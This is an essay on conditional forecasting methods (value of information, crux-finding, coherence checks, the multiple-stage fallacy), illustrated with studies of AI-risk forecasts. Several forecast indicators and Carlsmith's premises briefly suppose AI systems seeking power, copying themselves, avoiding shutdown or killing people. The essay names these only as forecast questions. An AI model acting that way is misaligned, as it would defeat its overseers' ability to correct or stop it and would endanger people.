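The last step was to rank the questions. An indicator is useful to a forecaster if it has a reasonable chance of going either way and if the answer would change her mind. Value of information combines the two. McCaslin and colleagues measure a change of mind with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a forecaster who moves from probability q to probability p, it is

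KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Writing U for the ultimate outcome and C for the indicator event, the value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance is already so certain that no question can be worth much to her on this scale. To compare people with different starting points, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the value of the best possible information, which would be learning the answer to the ultimate question itself:

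Maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

The resulting percentage is the share of her uncertainty about U that she expects the indicator to remove.

Suppose a forecaster gives U a 5% chance and C a 20% chance. She will raise her forecast of U to 13% if C happens and lower it to 3% if C doesn't. Her answers are coherent, because by the law of total probability 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. She has a 20% chance of moving up by 8 points and an 80% chance of moving down by 2, so the average size of the move is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points. The upward and downward moves cancel out on average, since otherwise she would already have reason to change her forecast.

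With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.069 if C happens and 0.007 if it doesn't. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.069 + 0.8 × 0.007 ≈ 0.019, which is 6.8% of the maximum, 0.286.

A more dramatic event, D, would raise her forecast to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening. If D doesn't happen, her forecast falls to (5% − 0.5%) / 99%, or about 4.5%.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
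| Chance of the event | 20% | 1% |
| Forecast of U if it happens | 13% | 50% |
| Forecast of U if it doesn't | 3% | 4.5% |
| Average size of the move | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Share of maximum value of information | 6.8% | 4.3% |

C is the better indicator on both measures, although D would change the forecast far more if it happened. D does much better on the second measure than on the first because the divergence grows faster than the size of the change. Rankings by value of information can therefore depend heavily on people's estimates for rare and extreme events, which are their least reliable estimates. The interviewers' 10% rule was partly meant to guard against this, but they still noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events.

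### Measuring what would reduce a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. McCaslin and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the value of discrimination. If two people give U the probabilities a and b, their disagreement is what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right:

Disagreement = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

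The value of discrimination is the disagreement today minus the disagreement they can expect once they know whether C happened:

VOD = Disagreement now − [P(C) × Disagreement if C + P(not C) × Disagreement if not C]

The two people may disagree on the probability of C, so McCaslin and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds in the formula. A negative result means that the two people can expect to disagree more.

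The forecaster who gives U a 5% chance and a colleague who gives it 1% may disagree only about how likely C is. Suppose both would give U a 10% chance if C happened and no chance otherwise, but she gives C a 50% chance and he gives it 10%. They will agree about U once they know whether C happened, so C is a perfect crux.

Suppose instead that both give C a 20% chance. Her forecast would move to 13% if C happened and 3% if it didn't, as before, and his would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap between them is 4 points now, and would be 10 points if C happened and 2.5 if it didn't. The expected gap is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 points, the same as today. The value of discrimination is slightly below zero, even though both of them would learn something.

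If two people agree on the probability of an event, and the same person would have the higher forecast of the main question whether or not the event happened, then learning whether it happened can't be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts in percentage points. A good crux has to be an event whose probability they dispute, or one that could change which of them has the higher forecast.

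### What the forecasters found informative

The superforecasters in the case study gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%, and the experts gave it 16.8%. The table shows the average answers for some of the leading questions. "Risk multiplier" is the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by the unconditional probability. "Value" is the question's value of information as a share of the maximum.

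| Indicator | Superforecasters: chance | Risk multiplier | Value | Experts: chance | Risk multiplier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't help, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | not asked | | |
| AI locks many people out of assets, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
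| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be cheap to make, by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| High AI investment, but alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
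| No AI that is both generally capable and aligned, by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

"Aligned" here means that the system does well on tests of whether it behaves as people intend, and that safety researchers are confident in it.

Both groups ranked the lockout first among the questions for 2030, but one person accounts for most of its score among the superforecasters. That forecaster gave the lockout a 0.5% chance and would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25% of the maximum under the formula. The other seven forecasters' scores must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, which would put the lockout below the questions on revenue and pathogens. On average, the lockout would hardly have changed their forecasts of extinction.

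McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean, since in such a small group an outlier may represent a real faction. That's a fair point about whose views to count, but using the mean makes the order of the list fragile, and no difference between two questions in either group was statistically significant. They also repeatedly resampled the answers to see which question would do best, and found that the shutdown of a power-seeking AI was the most robust of the superforecasters' later questions.

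The experts found the questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, with an average value of 5.9% for the later questions and 0.6% for the earlier ones. This difference held up when McCaslin and colleagues removed any single question or respondent. If these experts are typical of people worried about AI, what happens by 2030 will do little to change those people's minds.

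### From a list to a tree

Some indicators may carry the same information, so ranking them separately doesn't produce a tree. Seven of the superforecasters therefore also gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four leading questions: the lockout, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. They put the risk of extinction at 0.3 times their current estimate if none of the four happened, and 10.7 times if all four did.

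The tree is easier to read with only the questions about the pathogens and the deaths. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, in which case they would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.94% to 6.2%. If neither happened, they would roughly halve the 0.94% estimate.

The starting figure of 0.94% is almost four times the 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023. Two people had raised their forecasts about fourfold by the time they finished the combinations in the first half of 2024. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself might have changed their minds. These forecasters' estimates changed more between surveys than they would have in response to most of the indicators.

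### Comparison with existing questions

Forecasting websites already had hundreds of questions about AI, so McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people trade on questions with play money. The same superforecasters rated both sets, and nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten existing ones. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

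The highest-scoring popular question, on whether researchers would solve the alignment of superintelligence, reached 0.28% of the maximum. Questions on whether AI would make films or how well language models would play chess scored almost zero. Without the one extreme answer about the lockout, the interview questions' average for 2030 would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still several times the popular questions' average of 0.12%.

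The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the organisers chose most of the 13 for doing well in the first round and the ten for their popularity. They also included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the first-round rankings, and the superforecasters gave these an average of 0.14%, about the same as the popular questions. Much of the advantage may therefore come from screening questions for value of information, which a website could do with the questions it already has.

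Interviews can still bring in subjects that the public neglects. Harm caused by AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions and 7% of those on the websites' questions. For alignment, the shares were 20% and 12%. One of the researchers compared the experts' 31 ideas about alignment with existing questions and judged that only two were mostly or fully covered.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) made some of the results public. The series contains the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators and four conditional pairs, each linking one indicator to extinction. The indicators are the lockout, deep learning revenue, the power-seeking AI and the million deaths. McCaslin and colleagues worried that such long and technical questions would attract few forecasters, in which case it wouldn't matter how informative they were.

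### Bringing two camps together

A separate project set out to find questions that would reduce disagreement. Experts and superforecasters had ended the institute's 2022 tournament far apart on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

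*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven of the 22 participants were experts concerned about AI, referred by the funder's staff and the effective altruism community. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030.

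The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

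Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the best cruxes would be expected to close about 5% of the gap by 2030, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without such a demonstration.

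The arithmetic of conditional forecasts explains part of this poor result. If a sceptic's forecast is 0.1% and she gives an event a 20% chance, her forecast can't coherently rise above 0.1% / 20% = 0.5% if the event happens. Only an event she considers very improbable could raise her forecast to 25%, and such events add little to the expected reduction in disagreement. For any likely crux, nearly all of the convergence therefore has to come from the concerned side becoming less worried.

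The two sides were also uncertain about different things. The concerned group's leading cruxes were mostly about alignment and whether research on it would succeed, while the sceptics' cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which are among the easiest things to measure, were not strong cruxes. Both groups found it informative whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

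The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. So a large part of the dispute over this century is about how long very capable AI will take to become AI that controls what happens, and no indicator due by 2030 provides much evidence about how long that will take.

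### When the same event points both ways

Even a seemingly clear warning sign can be hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study was surprised that experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if the lockout happened as if it didn't. A warning shot suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which could reduce the risk.

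The institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that these experts might expect a lockout to provoke little reaction or to be hard to reverse. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which overlapped heavily with these experts, would lower its estimates after a series of escalating warning shots that killed people or did great damage. The expert who proposed the lockout had imagined an inadequate response to it, and some respondents may have assumed the same, although the question's final wording didn't require it.

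The question about aligned AI in 2070 is even more ambiguous. It resolves positively if capable AI exists but isn't aligned, or if capable AI doesn't exist. The experts saw a positive resolution as a bad sign and raised their estimates of extinction risk by half. The superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth, probably because they took it to mean that AI had stalled. Both responses make sense, but the two groups were imagining different scenarios.

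### Hickman's objection to a shared list

Molly Hickman, who worked on both of the institute's studies, argues that a shared list of conditions is a poor way to compare people who think about the world differently. Each person reasons with basic concepts, which she calls primitives. In her example, Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence", so learning how a government handled one crisis tells him how it would handle another. Bernice treats the two crises as separate. Asking about both is therefore nearly redundant for Arjun but essential for Bernice.

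If the organisers give both of them the same list and compare their scores, the organisers will learn which items each finds important, but not why. They could also miss the real disagreement if the concept that matters most to Bernice isn't on the list. The adversarial collaboration is some evidence for Hickman's view, since the two sides' best questions had little in common.

Hickman's alternative is for each person to build a tree and then forecast using the other's. Bernice could keep the structure of Arjun's tree, put in her own probabilities and see what forecast results. They could then see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters, or how the events are related. They might also find something that one of them had never considered. Hickman thinks correcting someone else's tree is easier than starting from nothing.

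The institute's measures would still work if people exchanged trees, because both people end up answering the same questions. The main drawback is that Hickman's approach requires each expert to rate more questions, and experts in the case study were happy to be interviewed but much less keen on rating. It would also be hard to use with larger groups, since each person in a group of ten would have to work through nine other trees. The approach seems best suited to a few people whose disagreement matters a lot, or to one representative from each camp.

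Language models might make candidate questions easier to find. At a forecasting conference in 2023, Hickman and Rajashree Agrawal asked half the people in a room to write indicators for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated these indicators alongside ones from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose, without knowing which were which. On average, they found the model's indicators more informative. The test was very small and GPT-3.5 is now old, so a proper trial with current models is worth doing, and it would be cheap.

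### Uses since 2024

No one seems to have repeated the full sequence of interviews, drafting, rating and ranking on a large scale in 2025 or 2026, but work on its parts has continued. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the adversarial collaboration in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

Hickman now works at Metaculus, where in February 2026 she announced a contest for links between questions, with a $5,000 prize pool. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial service that shows forecasts under several assumptions alongside the unconditional forecast. One example is OpenAI's market value after it goes public, with and without the assumption that it first releases a much better model. The service gives customers the branches of a tree, but they have to decide which conditions are worth asking about.

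McCaslin and colleagues also propose a test that nobody can run until 2030. Once the first indicators have resolved, the institute could ask the same people for their new probability of extinction and compare it with the one they said they would have. The comparison would show whether people can predict how evidence will change their minds, though not whether they are right about extinction. Every value in the rankings depends on people being able to make that prediction.

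## Checking conditional answers against unconditional ones

Nobody will know for decades whether a forecast about 2050 was accurate, but anyone can check today whether a forecaster's answers are coherent, meaning that they agree with one another under the rules of probability. Coherence doesn't make the answers right, since someone who is certain that AI will never affect anything can be coherent. But if the answers contradict one another, at least one of them must be wrong, and it may be the conditional forecast that people want to use.

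### Averages

The simplest check is whether a forecaster's answers obey the law of total expectation. For growth in 2030, the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected 2.0% with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities for the three scenarios gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.47%

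Their stated forecast was 2.5%, so the fit is almost exact. The fit is slightly looser for 2050: the weighted averages are 2.6% for growth and 57.6% for labour force participation, compared with stated forecasts of 2.5% and 58.3%.

The AI experts' conditional and unconditional forecasts are much less consistent. For 2050, their median growth forecasts were 2.6% under slow progress, 4.0% under moderate progress and 5.3% under rapid progress, and on average they gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% chance. Even if growth under rapid progress were also only 4.0%, the weighted average would be 0.38 × 2.6% + 0.62 × 4.0% ≈ 3.5%, which is higher than their unconditional forecast of 3.0%.

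Neither result shows whether the people in these groups were coherent, because the law applies to the means of one person's beliefs and these figures are group medians. Even a coherent person's medians can break the law. Someone who gives growth of 2% a 90% chance and growth of 12% a 10% chance has an unconditional median of 2%, but the weighted average of her two cases is 3%.

Taking medians across people adds another distortion, because the person in the middle on one question may be at the edge on the next. These three invented forecasters are all coherent:

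| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth otherwise | Growth if rapid | Unconditional growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Forecaster 2 | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Forecaster 3 | 60% | 2% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 4% | 2.6% |

The medians in the bottom row imply unconditional growth of 2.4%, not 2.6%. A group's median probabilities can even fail to sum to one. When Karger and colleagues pooled their economists and AI experts, the medians for the three scenarios were 30%, 50% and 10%, which sum to 90%. Incoherent individual answers can also produce medians that happen to be consistent, so organisers need to check each person's answers before combining them.

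### Bounds

A person's unconditional forecast must lie between her lowest and highest scenario forecasts. Unlike the weighted-average rule, this one holds for medians as well as means. In every scenario, the outcome has at least a 50% chance of falling at or below the highest scenario median. It therefore has at least that chance overall, so the unconditional median can't be higher. By the same reasoning, it can't be below the lowest scenario median.

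For yes-or-no outcomes, two answers are enough to limit a third. An outcome A is at least as likely as A and the condition C together, so

P(A) ≥ P(A|C) × P(C), and therefore P(C) ≤ P(A) / P(A|C)

In METR's pilot, the superforecasters' median probability for a threefold acceleration of AI progress was 8%, rising to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. A forecaster who gave both answers can consistently assign that milestone a probability of at most 8% / 18% = 44%, and only if she thinks acceleration can't happen without it. If she gives acceleration a 5% chance without the milestone, then by the law of total probability she should give the milestone a 23% chance.

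The experts' median probability of acceleration was 20% unconditionally and 20.5% conditional on the milestone. These answers are consistent with any probability of the milestone up to 98%. If an expert who gave them thinks the milestone has a 50% chance, she must give acceleration a 19.5% chance without it, so missing the milestone would barely change her forecast. If she thinks acceleration would have only a 5% chance without the milestone, she must be 97% sure that AI will reach it. Both views are odd but possible, so it would be worth asking her which one she holds.

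These limits apply to one person's answers, not to the median answers of ten superforecasters or eight experts. Suppose three people put the probability of acceleration at 8%, 20% and 1%, the probability of acceleration given the milestone at 9%, 25% and 18%, and the probability of the milestone at 80%, 70% and 5%. Each person's answers are coherent. The medians are 8%, 18% and 70%, which would be incoherent as one person's answers because 70% of 18% is 12.6%, more than the 8% given for acceleration overall.

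### Spread

A forecaster can pass both of these checks and still be incoherent about how uncertain she is. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures the spread of a forecast. Suppose she assigns probability p to rapid progress. Her forecast for growth has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁ if progress is rapid, mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀ if it isn't, and mean m and standard deviation s overall.

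The expected value of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. By the law of total expectation,

s² + m² = p(s₁² + m₁²) + (1 − p)(s₀² + m₀²)

Since m = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, subtracting m² from both sides gives

s² = ps₁² + (1 − p)s₀² + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)²

A forecaster's overall variance for growth is the average of her variances with and without rapid progress, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, plus a term that increases with the distance between the two means. None of these terms can be negative. So if she is very unsure about growth with rapid progress, or expects it to be very different from growth without it, she can't be confident about growth overall unless she thinks rapid progress is unlikely.

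Suppose her unconditional forecast is 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. She gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth of 4.5% in that case, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Her mean for the other case must be (2.5% − 0.3 × 4.5%) / 0.7 ≈ 1.64%, which looks reasonable. The variances don't fit, however:

- Overall variance: 1.2² = 1.44
- Variance within the rapid case: 0.3 × 2² = 1.20
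- Distance between the means: 0.3 × 0.7 × (4.5 − 1.64)² ≈ 1.71
- Left for the other case: 1.44 − 1.20 − 1.71 = −1.47

Dividing by 0.7 gives the other case a variance of about −2.1, which is impossible. To be coherent without changing anything else, she would have to raise her overall standard deviation to at least 1.7 points or lower her probability of rapid progress to about 16%.

The same mistake can be found from percentiles, without assuming anything about the shape of the forecaster's distribution. If rapid progress happens, growth has an even chance of exceeding the median she gave for that scenario. So if she gives rapid progress more than a 20% chance, growth has more than a 10% chance overall of exceeding that median, and her unconditional 90th percentile can't be below it. If the unconditional forecast in the example above is a normal curve, its 90th percentile is 4.0%, which is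 inconsistent with her median of 4.5% under rapid progress.

### How the economists' survey handled incoherence

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each person's medians. They looked for cases where:

- the unconditional forecast was far from the weighted average of the scenario forecasts
- it lay outside the range of the scenario forecasts
- the scenario forecasts didn't rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress
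- AI progress moved the outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of participants' forecasts
- AI progress moved the outcome in different directions in 2030 and 2050
- a forecast fell outside broad limits, such as −2% to 30% for growth and 25% to 85% for participation
- unemployment and the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs added up to more than 100%

Several of these describe unusual opinions rather than errors. Someone who thinks moderate AI progress would help workers and rapid progress would replace them should give forecasts that rise and then fall. Karger and colleagues say that many reasonable forecasts could trigger a check, and that one of their aims was to catch typing mistakes.

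The first check, as printed, was extremely loose. It flagged an unconditional forecast only if the value implied by the scenario forecasts differed from it by more than five times the forecast itself. Someone who forecast growth of 2.5% would fail only if her scenario forecasts implied growth above 15% or below −10%. Nobody who forecast a participation rate of 61% could fail, because the scenario forecasts would have to imply a rate above 366%. The printed rule may contain a mistake.

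The organisers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers triggered a check, showed them those answers and invited them to revise. They told participants that they didn't have to change anything they believed, and offered another $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review. They didn't contact the general public. If a person's unconditional median still lay outside the range of their scenario medians, the organisers dropped that person's forecasts for that outcome and year. No other check led them to exclude forecasts.

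The process changed the panels' results only slightly. Economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, while their unconditional forecast stayed at 2.5%. The superforecasters' forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. The process had a much larger effect on the size of the public sample, which fell from 401 people to 261 in the main growth chart and 226 in the participation chart, which left out anyone with a missing forecast for either year. The people who remained may be more comfortable with numbers than the public as a whole.

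Karger and colleagues applied the variance check later, when they studied the sources of disagreement. They fitted one smooth curve to each person's unconditional forecast and another to the same person's forecast for rapid progress, using the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. From these curves they calculated the implied forecast for slow and moderate progress combined, and dropped the person's forecast if the implied variance was negative. In the main text they say this happened for 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the outcome and year, but the rates in their appendix run from 5.7% to 15.6%. The table gives the appendix figures for each group, with 2030 before the slash and 2050 after it.

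| Share dropped (%) | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 7.0 / 15.6 | 22.2 / 12.5 | 17.4 / 8.7 | 37.9 / 40.5 |
| Participation | 10.3 / 8.1 | 17.6 / 24.2 | 14.3 / 4.8 | 27.1 / 41.8 |
| Household income | 15.6 / 14.6 | 9.7 / 25.8 | 17.4 / 0.0 | 22.1 / 23.1 |
| Unemployment | 9.5 / 5.7 | 18.5 / 30.0 | 17.4 / 5.3 | 33.3 / 30.7 |
| Wealth share | 7.5 / 11.4 | 13.3 / 20.8 | 12.5 / 4.8 | 30.2 / 23.1 |

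Karger and colleagues say that superforecasters tended to have lower rates. That is true for 2050, but for 2030 their rate was higher than the economists' on all five outcomes. The numbers of people are small, though. For example, 17.4% is four of 23 superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues point out that a negative variance can arise either because the person's beliefs are incoherent or because the fitted curve misrepresents them. They fitted a normal curve, which is symmetrical and has thin tails, to the growth forecasts. Suppose someone gives rapid AI progress an 8% chance, expects growth of about 15% if it happens, and otherwise expects between 1% and 4%. Her unconditional 90th percentile can correctly be 4%, because the whole rapid case lies above it. A normal curve fitted to her percentiles leaves that case out, so the calculation gives a negative variance even though her beliefs are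 coherent.

Her case also shows that people who expect rapid AI progress to change the economy dramatically are the most likely to fail the variance check, because the differences between their scenarios account for the most variance. Dropping them makes the pace of AI progress appear to matter less to growth. The percentile check would have been a useful first step, since it would keep this forecaster and still catch the one who gave rapid progress a 30% chance.

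### Revising, dropping or adjusting

An incoherent set of answers doesn't reveal which answer is wrong. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 40% chance, and gives an outcome a 50% chance if AI reaches the milestone and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her unconditional probability should be 26%, but she says 40%. There are many ways to make her answers agree:

| | Milestone | Outcome if reached | Outcome if not | Unconditional |
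|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Change only the unconditional answer | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Change only the milestone | 75% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Change only the outcome if reached | 40% | 85% | 10% | 40% |
| Spread the change over all four | 43% | 54% | 15% | 32% |

Asking the respondent to revise her answers is the best option where it's practical, since only she can say whether she is more confident about the milestone or about its effects. But a tired respondent may change whichever number is easiest to change, and telling people their answers are unusual can push them towards the majority. The email about answers that contradicted 85% of participants carried some of this risk, despite the reassurance that came with it. An organiser could avoid that risk by writing only to people whose answers broke a rule of probability.

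Dropping her answers is simple and requires no guess about what she meant, but it discards information and can bias the sample, as the variance check shows.

The third option is to adjust the answers mathematically. *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making* (Moskowitz and Sarin, 1983) addresses this problem. One common method finds the coherent set of answers closest to the stated ones. The last row of the table shows the coherent set that minimizes the sum of the squared changes.

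A result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti supports adjusting incoherent answers. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is certain to have a lower total squared error. For example, if someone gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, her squared errors will add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever happens. Moving both answers to 50% guarantees a total of 0.50. The guaranteed gain can be tiny, though, and the adjusted answers may still be far from the truth.

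Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson (2011) adjusted and combined forecasts about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. They gave more weight to people who seemed more credible, for example because their answers were more coherent. The combined forecasts were more accurate than a simple average.

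Adjusting forecasts is riskier for questions about AI. Measuring adjustments by their squared size gives a move from 40% to 41% the same weight as a move from 0.1% to 1.1%, but the second would make a forecast of human extinction eleven times as high. Measuring changes in odds would avoid this problem but produce different answers. An organiser who adjusts forecasts should therefore publish the originals too, especially if the conditional forecast is what readers care about.

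### Long chains of conditional steps

Some forecasters calculate an unconditional probability by multiplying conditional ones, rather than estimating it directly. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this for the risk that AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the scenario into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had occurred.

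| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
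| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. Raising the probabilities of the first five steps by at most 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the product.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought the figure was much too low. One dispute about the report is whether its structure makes its estimate too low. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy, a name from Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

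The best-known example is from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance of winning the nomination came to about 2%, and he won it. A single result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the probabilities for the later stages should have been higher, because a candidate who survives the first three has shown that he is stronger than he looked. With probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product is 14%.

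Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in the way this requires, at least formally. They are psychologically hard to estimate, because a forecaster has to imagine that several things she doubts have already happened and then ask what else must be true. If she instead uses her unconditional probability for each step, she will underestimate the later ones whenever the steps tend to occur together. People may also avoid giving any step a probability close to 100%, even when it is nearly certain. If they give ten such steps 90% each, the combined probability is only 35%.

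Framing also affects the estimate. Someone who lists six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and gives each a 60% chance, ends up with a risk of about 5%. Someone who lists six things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe, and gives each a 90% chance, ends up with a 53% chance of safety and so a 47% risk. Neither set of estimates looks extreme. Soares's criticism was partly about framing, since he thought it more natural to see many routes to disaster than a single chain of requirements. But listing routes can push the estimate up, because people tend to give an event a higher total probability when someone spells out the different ways it could happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this effect in 1994.

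Carlsmith accepted that the fallacy was a real concern, but argued in a reply under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole has the opposite danger, because it can hide how many things must be true at once. He added an appendix with fewer premises, stated in both positive and negative forms. He conceded that this didn't address the objection that the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises were false. If AI could disempower humanity without all six premises being true, the product of their probabilities covers only part of the risk.

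A direct estimate provides a check on conditional answers. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes how Good Judgment, which runs the superforecasters' forecasting site, asked superforecasters to review his report and forecast its premises. Good Judgment separately asked them about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI that escapes human control.

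A forecaster's direct estimate must be at least as high as the product of her estimates for Carlsmith's steps, provided the direct question covers the same period and every catastrophe on his route. If the steps multiply to 2% but she gives the broader event 1%, her estimates are inconsistent. If her direct estimate is much higher than the product, she may be thinking of other routes, or she may have underestimated the later steps.

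Each person's conditional answers have to be compared with their own unconditional answer, because multiplying a group's median answers can be very misleading. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, a second gives 10% and 90%, and a third gives 50% and 50%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%. This makes the group look more worried than its typical member, whereas the usual complaint is that multiplying steps makes people look less worried than they are.

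A better test of the fallacy would randomly assign forecasters to estimate the same risk directly, in three steps, or in six steps. If the answers fell steadily as the number of steps rose, the format would be the cause. That wouldn't show which answer was most accurate, so it would help to include questions that resolve within a year or two.

### Dates given "if it happens at all"

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive often contain a condition that people leave out when they repeat the forecast. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median member of its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100.

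It is tempting to conclude that the experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the chance of AGI by any year is the chance that it arrives before 2100, multiplied by the chance that it arrives by that year if it arrives before 2100. For 2050, that is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The unconditional median is the year by which the total reaches 50%. The second factor must then be 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the unconditional median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast, which is later than 2050. How much later depends on the rest of the distribution. If the 75th percentile were 2065, for example, the unconditional median would be around 2057.

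The gap grows quickly as forecasters grow more doubtful about AGI. Someone who gives it a 60% chance before 2100 has an unconditional median at the 83rd percentile of her conditional forecast. If she gives it less than a 50% chance, she has no unconditional median before 2100, although she can still say that AGI will probably come by 2050 if it comes this century. As with the economists' medians, the 80% and 2050 figures may come from different people, so the calculation is exact only for someone who gave both answers.

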